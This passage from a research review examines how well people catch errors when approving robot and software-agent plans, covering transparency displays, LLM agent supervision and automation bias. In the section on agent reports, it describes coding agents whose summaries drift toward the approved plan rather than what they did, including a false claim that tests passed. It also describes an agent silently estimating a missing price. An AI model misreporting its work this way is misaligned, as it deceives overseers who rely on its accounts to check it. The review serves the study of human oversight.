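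That help also made people control the other features less consistently. This did no harm in the experiment, because the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature. If a robot asked about the height of the mug when the real problem was the laptop, people might pay less attention to the laptop than if it had asked nothing. Similarly, if a list highlighted "can?" as doubtful, a person might check that entry closely and skip over "drill".

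### What people liked and what they caught

Most of these experiments also asked people for their opinions, which poorly predicted how well they did. In Rosen and colleagues' experiment, people rated the stop button about as usable as the headset, although they judged collisions much less accurately with the button. In Perlmutter and colleagues' study, eight of the 20 participants preferred the robot without any visual display, 11 preferred the screen and one preferred the headset. Merker and colleagues found that five people preferred having the robot name its doubt, five preferred watching its movement and two preferred no guidance. In the Vienna study, 23 of the 31 visitors preferred speech and the tablet together, but there were too few missed errors to show whether that combination was more accurate.

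The table separates studies that measured whether people caught errors from studies that measured something else. It also gives the share of cases that contained an error, because people find errors more easily when they expect them.

| Study | People | Cases with an error | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna study | 31 | 42% | Catching detection errors |
| Rosen and colleagues | 32 | 50% | Catching collisions and recognising safe movements |
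| Gauthier and colleagues | 93 | All plans in the precondition group, some of the others | Predicting whether a plan would succeed |
| Perlmutter and colleagues | 20 | Varied with the robot's misunderstandings | Accuracy of confirmed commands, which partly reflects error-catching |
| Wozniak and colleagues | 56 | 100% | Speed and accuracy of repairs |
| Newbury and colleagues | 16 | Large planted error in half of the conditions | Compensating for an error |
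| Merker and colleagues | 12 | 100% | Quality of new demonstrations |
| Wang and colleagues | 14 | None planted | Understanding of the robot's limits, and usability |

Rosen and colleagues' experiment is the only one of the eight that reports sensitivity, and it tested judgements of movements, not lists, masks or symbolic plans. None of the eight experiments required anyone to find an error after a long run of correct displays, as a person checking a reliable robot would have to do.

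## Experiments in which operators accept or reject plans for unmanned vehicles

Military researchers have run some of the clearest tests of plan approval. In their simulations, software recommends a plan for one or more unmanned vehicles, and a person accepts or rejects it before the vehicles carry it out. The researchers decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong, so they can count how often people accept bad plans and reject good ones.

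### What the operator sees

Most of these experiments vary how much the software explains. Many build on *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), which sorts the information on a display into three levels. Level 1 is the plan and the agent's current state and goals. Level 2 is the reasoning behind the plan, including the constraints the agent took into account. Level 3 is the predicted outcome, including how likely the plan is to succeed. Chen and colleagues include uncertainty about the prediction in level 3, but later experiments usually treat it as a separate addition.

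In the drink example, level 1 might read "put can in recycling bin", level 2 "the can is empty", and level 3 "the can will land in the bin". A note on uncertainty might read "the can could still have liquid in it".

The levels come from Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, which says that people keep track of a changing situation by perceiving what is around them, working out what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Each stage depends on the one before, but Chen and colleagues don't think a display always needs all three levels. Someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its predicted result.

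A good display should lower people's trust in the software if the software is unreliable, since the model's purpose is not to increase trust. Chen and colleagues also distinguish overrides that correct a bad plan from overrides that replace it with another bad one. Most of the experiments below leave little room for a bad replacement because they offer only two options, so rejecting one selects the other.

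### Choosing between two plans

Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people direct unmanned vehicles on a series of missions. For each mission, an agent recommended plan A, and the participant could accept it or switch to plan B. The choice depended on things like the vehicles' speed and capabilities and what the commander wanted. Participants also received four intelligence messages, only two of which were relevant.

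The simplest display showed the plans without reasons. Another version gave reasons in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart, where the size and colour of each wedge stood for a factor such as speed. The fullest version also showed uncertainty by making wedges and vehicle icons see-through and adding notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

The table gives the results reported in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review of five studies. The last column gives sensitivity, calculated from those results with the standard formula. These values are approximate because the calculation uses group averages instead of each person's own answers.

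| Display | Bad recommendations rejected | Good recommendations rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 55% | 24% | 0.8 |
| With reasons | 67% | 13% | 1.6 |
| With reasons and uncertainty | 81% | 11% | 2.1 |

When given reasons, people accepted more of the good plans and rejected more of the bad ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Adding information about uncertainty raised the rejection rate for bad recommendations by 14 percentage points, but the acceptance rate for good ones by only 2. Neither addition measurably changed how long people took or how hard they felt they were working, although Chen and colleagues had expected the extra information to increase workload.

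These are among the most encouraging results for a checkpoint. Even so, people accepted almost half of the bad recommendations when they saw only the plans, and nearly a fifth with the fullest display. The supporting information was also always accurate, even when the agent recommended the wrong plan, and few robots could match that. If a robot has mistaken a full can for an empty one, its stated reason for throwing the can away will be wrong too.

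Two later experiments tested displays for IMPACT, a system that helps one person plan missions for several unmanned vehicles. In the first, by Stowers and colleagues, 53 students chose between two plans for each mission, and the agent's recommendation was wrong in three missions of every block of eight. Every version of the display gave reasons. One version added predictions, such as which vehicle would arrive first. Another added both predictions and uncertainty, and stated the assumptions made about uncertain points, for example that the search would find the missing man quickly. Stating such an assumption is useful at a checkpoint because a person with better information can dispute it.

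Students made more correct choices when the display included predictions and uncertainty. But the researchers separately report a significant effect only for accepting good recommendations, so the students may not have caught more of the bad ones. The recommendations were right in five of the eight missions, so a display that only made people more willing to agree could have increased the number of correct choices.

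The second IMPACT experiment analyzed data from 26 people and found no difference in performance between displays. A sample that small could easily miss a modest benefit, so the result is only weak evidence against displaying predictions or uncertainty.

Other studies in Bhaskara's review give mixed evidence on whether information beyond the reasons helps. In one, people watched a simulated robot accompany a squad of soldiers and answered questions about it whenever the simulation paused. They understood its reasoning and its likely future better when the display included predicted outcomes. When the display also included uncertainty, their scores were no longer clearly better than with the simpler displays. In another study, people chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot that had to arrive with enough fuel. They used more fuel when the display predicted the effects of each route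 than when it gave only reasons. Neither study measured whether people caught errors in a plan.

### Rerouting a convoy

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which each participant travelled in a simulated convoy with a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as a bomb or dense fog, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant accepted it or kept to the original route. While doing this, participants also watched camera images for threats, read messages from a commander and answered questions about the mission. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds.

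Each participant completed three missions of about half an hour. RoboLeader made six suggestions in each mission, two of them wrong. The commander told participants by message whether a hazard was real or had cleared, so they always had enough information to catch a wrong suggestion, and they could prevent the error by rejecting it. When they accepted a wrong suggestion, they had overlooked, forgotten or misjudged available information.

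Each experiment's analysis covered 60 people in three groups of 20. RoboLeader told one group only that it recommended a change of route. For the second group it also named the hazard, and the third group saw both the hazard and the age of the report about it, for example one hour.

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the planned route, and participants were told to assume that the detour was at least as safe. In the second, the map showed hazards on both routes, and RoboLeader's explanations were longer because they covered every hazard and rated its importance as high, medium or low.

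| Experiment | What RoboLeader gave | Bad suggestions accepted, of 6 | Catch rate | Good suggestions rejected, of 12 | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No reasons | 3.25 | 46% | 0.85 | 7% |
| First | Reasons | 1.14 | 81% | 1.10 | 9% |
| First | Reasons and report age | 2.65 | 56% | 0.75 | 6% |
| Second | No reasons | 1.00 | 83% | 3.75 | 31% |
| Second | Reasons | 0.90 | 85% | 3.80 | 32% |
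| Second | Reasons and report age | 1.50 | 75% | 3.10 | 26% |

In the first experiment, giving reasons cut the number of bad suggestions that people accepted by almost two-thirds, without significantly increasing false rejections or slowing people down. People could probably use the reasons to work out what to check. Someone who saw that a RoboLeader suggestion was meant to avoid fog could recall the commander's message that the fog had cleared. Without reasons, 6 of the 20 people accepted every bad suggestion and seem to have stopped checking altogether.

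Adding the age of the report undid most of this benefit, although it lengthened the message by only a few words. Wright and colleagues think participants found the age ambiguous because they hadn't been told how to use it. A four-hour-old report of fog might still be right, and someone who couldn't decide may have deferred to RoboLeader. The researchers also suggest that the extra information overwhelmed people, but that seems less likely because this group reported slightly less workload than the group that saw only reasons. A version with instructions for using the age would have helped to separate the two explanations, but they didn't test one.

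People's opinions were again a poor guide to their performance. In the first experiment, the group that caught the most errors gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust and usability scores. Chen and colleagues would not regard the low trust as a failure, since a third of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong.

### More caution or better judgement?

In the second experiment, the differences between the three groups in how many bad suggestions they caught were small enough to be due to chance. The group given no reasons caught 83% of the bad suggestions, compared with 46% for the group given no reasons in the first experiment. The only planned difference between these two groups was the extra information on the map. Wright and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency, even when the agent doesn't explain its suggestions.

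The false rejections suggest instead that people had become much readier to object. Without reasons, they rejected 31% of the good suggestions in the second experiment, up from 7% in the first. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, had hardly improved. Calculated roughly from the group averages, it was about 1.5, compared with 1.4 in the first experiment. Seeing hazards on the detour probably made many good detours look risky.

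People without reasons also scored no better overall in the second experiment, averaging 13.2 correct decisions out of 18, compared with 14.1 in the first. That difference could be due to chance. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 12. The comparison between experiments is also imperfect because the researchers recruited a separate group for each one instead of assigning people to them at random.

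For a convoy that might drive into a bomb, rejecting several good detours could do more harm than accepting one bad one, since the detours were meant to avoid danger. The same shift towards caution could be an improvement for a robot about to throw something away, because wrongly rejecting a plan usually wastes only a little time.

Longer explanations can also take attention away from other work. In the second experiment, people who saw reasons and report ages spotted an average of 40 threats on the cameras, while those who saw only reasons spotted 48, a difference of borderline statistical significance. A factory worker who supervises a robot while doing another job might face the same problem, and a test that covered only the robot's plans would not reveal it.

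### Household and factory robots

These experiments resemble a real checkpoint more closely than many robot studies do, because people had to accept or reject plans, some of which were wrong. However, several features of the experiments made checking easier than it would be in routine use.

Most importantly, errors were common in these experiments. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, and the agent in the first IMPACT experiment was wrong three times in eight, so participants had good reason to stay alert. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. If only 1% of a robot's plans were wrong, about 7% of operators' rejections would be right, even if they rejected wrong plans and correct plans at the same rates as participants using Mercado and colleagues' best display.

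Participants in the RoboLeader experiments trained for about an hour and a half and had to score 90% on a test before they could start. A factory could require this of its workers, but someone who has just bought a household robot is unlikely to accept it. The sessions lasted about two hours, which is too short to show how people behave after months with the same machine. The researchers excluded five recruits who fell asleep during the sessions.

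Errors were easier to repair with only two options, because participants who rejected a detour automatically kept the original route, which was correct whenever the detour was wrong. By contrast, a person who rejects the list "can, drill" still has to supply the right list or ask the robot for another.

In other ways, the task was harder than checking a robot at home. The participants had to watch for snipers at the same time, whereas someone checking a list before a robot clears the table usually has no such second task. The person at home may also know the objects well, while the participants, mostly students in their early twenties, had learned the map symbols that day. But mistakes had no real consequences, as in the Vienna study.

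The finding most likely to carry over to home robots is that a robot's reason for its plan helps when people can check it against something else they know. RoboLeader's participants had the commander's messages. At home, people might rely on what they can see or remember. If a robot gives "the can is empty" as its reason for throwing a can away, someone who just opened the can will know that's wrong. Someone approving the plan by phone from another room may have no way to tell, and the reason could make them more confident in a bad plan.

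## Experiments in which people check the plans and records of software agents

Software agents do tasks on a computer, such as booking flights, searching websites or writing code. Many write a plan in ordinary language before they start, much like a robot's symbolic plan, and leave a record of what they did. Researchers don't need a robot to test people on these plans, so they can recruit more participants. The checks are often harder than those in the vehicle experiments, where rejecting one plan selected the other. People who supervise a software agent usually have to find the mistake and work out the correction themselves.

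### Trusting good and bad plans alike

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an assistant for everyday tasks built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant wrote a plan for each of six tasks and then carried it out in a simulation, with no real money or bookings. Three of the plans had flaws. About half of the participants could edit each plan before the assistant started. Within each half, one group approved or corrected every action during the task, while the other let the assistant work alone.

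All participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They trusted good plans in 75–97% of cases, depending on the task and the group, but distrusted flawed plans in only 3–27%. The gap arose because most people trusted nearly every plan.

The table shows how many of the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans trusted each plan. The last column gives the success rate for those who also let the assistant work alone.

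| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Good | 95% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

These people distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the good ones, so their sensitivity was roughly zero. Even the simplest display in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues gave a sensitivity of about 0.8. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers' ratings of the plans didn't always predict whether they worked. The credit card plan had a flaw but usually worked, so trusting it was reasonable.

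The currency task is the clearest test because its plan always failed when nobody could edit it. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one main step. But the assistant turned each main step into a single action, so it carried out one transaction and skipped the other. Someone reading the plan would see both transactions and have no reason to object unless they remembered this rule from the tutorial. Participants in the PerceptTwin study similarly misjudged a robot's plans even though they knew it had one arm.

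GPT-3.5-turbo is now an old model, and current agents plan much better. Better planning reduces the number of flawed plans but doesn't make people better at recognising them. Participants also had little at stake, earning a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. One wrote that planning was hard and that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

### Editing can make a good plan worse

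Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, and editing lowered the average from 3.8 to 3.6 in one group and 3.7 in the other. Editing improved only the currency plan, by separating the two transactions. Success on that task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%, so most people did not fix the flaw.

Editing made all three good plans worse, as well as the flawed plan for the TV repair. The largest drop was in the alarm task, which succeeded in 89–95% of cases when people couldn't edit the plan and 75–82% when they could. Spoiling a good plan counts as a false rejection, and it is worse than saying no because the agent then acts on the spoiled version.

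Participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have removed details that the assistant needed. The harm may also have been slightly greater than reported, because the researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

Whether editing is worthwhile depends on the share of plans that are flawed, which was half in this experiment. If editing affected every flawed plan as it did the currency plan, and every good plan as it did the alarm plan, it would raise overall success only when more than about 54% of plans were flawed. Two tasks are too few to give a reliable threshold, but it is fairly clear that editing becomes less useful as an agent improves, because fewer plans need repair and more good plans can be made worse.

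### Errors that appear after approval

Of 717 plans with the top rating, 235 still led to a wrong result. In almost half of these failures, the assistant chose the right actions but filled in a wrong detail, such as an amount or a date. In almost as many, it failed to produce a valid action, and in fewer than 3% it chose the wrong action.

Approving the plan for the trip to Japan was not enough. The plan was correct, but when the assistant had to choose from several itineraries, it often picked one that didn't match the request. People who approved each action could catch this, and their success rate was 22–23%, compared with 3–6% when the assistant worked alone. More than three-quarters of their trips still went wrong, although they had the chance to stop the mistakes.

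*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review that also covers physical agents, makes the general point that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of an individual action. For a robot, those details might be the position of the can or the angle of the gripper.

Involving people during the task helped more consistently than letting them edit the plan, but it took more effort. Neither kind of involvement significantly raised average success across the six tasks. The group with both kinds succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 54% for the group with neither.

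Other evidence suggests that changing when people step in does not make them much better at fixing errors. Chaoran Chen and colleagues compared several strategies for overseeing agents that operate a computer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) summarises the result: the choice of strategy affected people's exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. A strategy that reduces this exposure could still make an agent safer, but people may fail to correct a bad action even when the system pauses for their approval.

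### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

Sensible steps can also mislead people who check finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about AI agents.

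In the first study, participants could edit the plan, watch the agent, take over the browser and approve actions that couldn't be undone. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts at the set tasks ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. A plan to find and compare the ticket and pass prices would have looked fine beforehand.

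The second study used finished runs, so it didn't test approval before action. Participants decided whether the agent's answer was correct with the help of one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, or a checklist. The checklist showed what a correct answer required, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests. With any of the summaries, participants could also consult the full record.

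| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 minutes |

Each summary came with its own set of tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Each percentage for wrong answers is also based on only about two dozen judgements. But the participants' explanations give another reason to be wary of flowcharts. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often justified their decision by saying that the agent's process was reasonable or logical, or that they might have followed it themselves.

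In the aquarium example, the boxes in a flowchart might read "open aquarium website", "find ticket prices" and "compare with annual pass". A person checking them can see that the approach makes sense, but not whether the agent carried it out correctly, because the boxes would be the same if the agent read the price for the wrong day. A requirement such as "use the youth price for the five-year-old" directs attention to the result, and an assumption such as "the family lives outside Washington State" reveals a choice that a flowchart can easily hide.

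In the third study, the researchers compared the original interface with a new one that combined the checklist with the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant evidence. People who correctly spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the original, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the original, a difference of only two judgements out of 48.

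The new interface doesn't seem to have helped people catch errors. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgements came from participants rejecting fewer right answers. When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

The ticks on the checklist may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as complete still received a green tick. People also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and overlook errors elsewhere. A robot that ticked off "can identified" and "path clear" could have the same effect if it based both the ticks and the plan on the same faulty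 perception.

### Checks that miss the defect

People can also do a lot of checking without testing the part that is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In two others, the code visibly failed the checks, and in the remaining two it was correct. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

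Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). Their confidence that the code met every requirement was almost as high when they missed the defect as when they fixed it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it.

The researchers traced where the attempts failed. In 65 of the 71, people did some checking beyond the automatic test. In 40, they tested something related to the requirements, and in 35, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 (86%) and repaired it in 26 of those 30 (87%). Two more repairs came from people who inspected or changed the code without a test that could reveal the defect. The largest drops in these counts therefore came before people had useful evidence.

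One task was to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose the error, nor would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To choose that test, a person has to consider that the code might mishandle refunds. Many participants instead asked the agent to check its own work or repeated an example that had already passed.

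Participants who were more skilled in the programming language Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no clear effect. He and colleagues found that people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent's result was correct. So a cook may judge a kitchen robot's plan better than someone who has used many robots but seldom cooks.

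Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the tendency to relax after a success.

The effect of feedback may last longer. After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had been wrong, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

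Surveys are a poor way to measure missed errors, because people who miss an error may never learn that they did. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as more noticeable than did people who only thought it could happen. But people who had experienced the failure without noticing it would probably have counted themselves in the second group.

### More time and more willingness to approve

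Of these studies, *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) is the closest to a modern checkpoint. Developers review a coding agent's plan before it changes any files, using a display built to separate the agent's assumptions and main decisions from the technical details. A label marks each assumption as something the agent found in the existing code, a claim by an outside source, something the agent will test later, or a guess. Developers can comment on any part, edit the text, reject an assumption or add a test that the finished work must pass.

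A robot could label its assumptions in the same way. If it plans to throw away a can as empty, the person would want to know whether it weighed the can or guessed from a picture.

Sixteen developers planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex, two widely used coding agents. They spent an average of 18 minutes on review and revision with Waypoint and 8 minutes without it. They also made 20 requests for tests or evidence with Waypoint, compared with 6 without it, and 15 corrections or additions to what the software should do, compared with 7.

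Participants reported more control with Waypoint, and their rated willingness to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes rose from 3.38 to 3.88 out of 5. In a direct comparison, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a short quiz about the code and the plan did not differ significantly.

The experiment can't show whether the extra willingness was justified, because the researchers planted no errors in the plans. Agents later implemented all 32 approved plans, and every result passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, as did 16 versions that agents wrote without a plan. Because no version failed, the longer review could not have improved the test results.

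The tests didn't cover everything. One agent with an ordinary plan finished only the server's part of the work, leaving out the planned web and mobile changes, and still passed. Felder and colleagues therefore traced the developers' own requests from the approved plans into the code. Agents followed 31 of 33 requests with Waypoint and 11 of 18 without it. The comparison is rough because the two sets of requests were different, but it suggests that an agent may be more likely to follow a request if the plan states how to check it. Most of the requests that agents ignored in the ordinary plans were for tests or step-by-step delivery.

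Before building Waypoint, the researchers interviewed ten software practitioners about their habits. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or moving straight past them. Five had approved plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could inspect the code later or undo the change. That habit would be risky with a robot that pours drinks away, because that action can't be undone.

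### Reports that drift back to the plan

Checking the work afterwards is also harder if the person relies on the agent's own summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such summaries with automatic logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a summary mentioned only about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Some omission is inevitable, because a typical session had 59 actions, more than most people would want to read.

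For the sessions with a written plan, the researchers calculated

drift = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

Here, C is the share of the report's sequence of actions that also appears, in the same order, in the plan or the log. A positive value means the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did. The median was zero, so reports didn't usually resemble the plan more. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan.

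Someone who approved a plan may later want to know whether the agent followed it, but the agent's summary may match the plan best when its actions matched it least. The measure is coarse because it sorts all actions into six types and a typical report makes only four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found more obvious mismatches, such as a report that all tests had passed when the log contained no test run. A robot's log of motor positions or its camera recordings would be safer to check than its written account of the job.

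### What carries over to robots

The finding most likely to apply to robots is that people accept plans that look sensible. A household robot's symbolic plan is much like the plans that He and colleagues tested, which were short, tidy lists of steps in plain language. If a language model writes the robot's plan, the wording will usually be fluent even when a step is wrong.

Editing a robot's plan will probably cause harm, as it did with software agents, when the plan has to follow rules that the person can't see. If a robot treats each line of its plan as one action, for example, a person who combines "open fridge" and "take out milk" into a single line could make it skip one of them. Deleting "drill" from a list of objects is less risky because the person doesn't need to know how the software interprets a step, but they could still delete an object that the robot needs to avoid.

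Physical scenes may be easier to check than code or websites. A person can compare a robot's object list, such as "can, drill", with the table at a glance, while someone checking an aquarium ticket price has to find the right web page. People also know their own homes better than the participants in these experiments knew the code or websites. They could therefore catch a larger share of wrong or missing objects than the 39% of silent defects caught in code. The advantage is smaller when the person approves the plan by phone, and it disappears for errors they can't see, such as a wrong assumption that the gripper can hold a wet glass.

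Robots are also harder to check because a person can't have one throw away the drink as a trial, whereas a programmer can run a piece of code several times before accepting it. A simulated preview is the nearest substitute, but it tests the plan only in the digital copy. Participants spent about four minutes on each answer in the last Microsoft study and several minutes on each programming task, but few people would spend more than a few seconds on a robot's plan for one can.

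The Microsoft results suggest that, in those seconds, the display could show what should be true at the end and what the robot is assuming next to the steps, for example "can in bin, drill still on table, can assumed empty". None of these studies tested this on a robot.

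## Research on over-reliance on automation, and remedies

People in the vehicle and software experiments often approved flawed plans even when they had the information to reject them. Psychologists found the same behaviour in simulated cockpits in the 1990s and called it automation bias. They divided it into two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when someone in the drink example approves the list "can, drill". An omission error is missing something because the machine didn't flag it, as when someone approves the list "can" although there are two cans to throw away.

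### The cockpit experiments

The best-known demonstration is an experiment Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and gauges. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the researchers told this group that the aid was highly reliable but not infallible, and that the instruments were always right.

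Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The percentages in the table come from the averages in Skitka's *Automation*, a report on the experiment for NASA.

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events that the aid failed to announce | 41% | 3% |
| Followed wrong instructions | 65% | Not applicable |
| Responded correctly to the other 88 events | 94% | 82% |
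| Responded correctly overall | 89% | 84% |

Both groups faced the same six unannounced events, so the aid seems to have caused the extra misses. A robot's list could have the same effect. Someone who would name both cans if asked what to throw away might approve a list that includes only one. The aid also improved overall performance, so over-reliance is easy to overlook in average scores.

The students estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain why they followed it. Their sense of responsibility predicted their behaviour better. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

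Conditions were harder than at most checkpoints because the joystick needed constant attention and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency, or monitoring a machine too little, occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. The RoboLeader participants, some of whom accepted every bad suggestion, also had several jobs at once. A person at home can stop what they are doing while the robot waits, but a factory worker supervising three robots may not be able to.

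Experience doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance on automation. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew a simulator with displays like those of a Boeing 747-400. Researchers reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When a false fire alert appeared, nearly all of them shut down the engine, although they later said on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

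Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there. Someone who approved "can, drill" might likewise later feel sure that they had compared it with the table. Asking people how carefully they checked is therefore a poor substitute for counting the errors they caught.

### Following a robot through smoke

*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (Robinette and colleagues, Georgia Tech, 2016) describes a test of over-reliance on a physical robot. A hidden researcher controlled a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led 42 volunteers, mostly students, to a meeting room. With some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. With several others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

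The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door they had entered through. They followed its directions no matter how badly it had performed earlier. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

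The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought the experiment required them to follow it. The back exit was also a real exit, so following the robot there was not clearly a mistake, unlike obeying an aid that the gauges contradicted. The dark room is therefore better evidence of over-reliance than the back exit.

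The robot gave the volunteers no plan to inspect and didn't wait for their approval, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often people would catch errors at a checkpoint. It suggests that a robot's past mistakes may not make people more careful with its next instruction, at least in an emergency. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes. A household robot that waits for an answer puts people under less pressure than an emergency does, so they might remember its past mistakes, such as picking up the wrong object the day before.

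### Crowd workers, householders and trained operators

Some experiments find little or no automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared studies of AI tools that explain their advice and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. The count is approximate because their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.

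Five of the studies that found automation bias asked crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave people with relevant expertise tasks unlike their own work. Another three gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts realistic tasks.

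Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to check. Experts' knowledge could also explain the pattern, since they can often judge a case from the raw data without the AI's explanation. Either way, the survey doesn't guarantee that experts are safe from over-reliance, because the pilots who received the false fire alert were experts doing a realistic task.

The survey gives companies reason for concern if they pay crowd workers to approve robot plans remotely. Those workers earn more by clicking faster, and if the robot puts a drill in the bin, the drill isn't theirs. Householders have more reason to check, and they know their own belongings, so they are something like experts when the task is to check a list of objects. They know much less about what makes a symbolic plan workable for a one-armed robot. Trained operators may know both the objects and the robot, but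 they are also the most likely to supervise several machines and go weeks without seeing an error. None of the robot experiments described earlier compared these groups.

The display's format may also matter. Ziadeh and Knoche note that when AI highlights parts of an image, tired users may look only at those parts. So if the display puts a box around one can, a person could be less likely to notice another can without a box.

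### Deciding before seeing the robot's answer

One remedy is to have people form their own view first. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied more on an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming a view. At a checkpoint, the person could list what they want thrown away before the screen shows the robot's list and marks any differences.

This would use up much of the time that a prefilled list saves, because participants in the study by Peng and colleagues took far longer to write lists than to edit them. A quicker version would ask only how many objects the robot should take. If the person answered "two" and the list had one entry, software could flag the mismatch without relying on anyone to notice it.

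The Vienna museum study comes closest to testing, with a robot, whether people catch more errors when they know the right answer first. Visitors arranged objects themselves before the robot Pepper described them, and they still let some errors pass. The study had no comparison group of visitors who hadn't arranged the objects, so it remains unclear whether knowing the answer helped.

People can also defer to automation after making their own decision. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own answer, questioned a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was wrong on one of each person's four questions.

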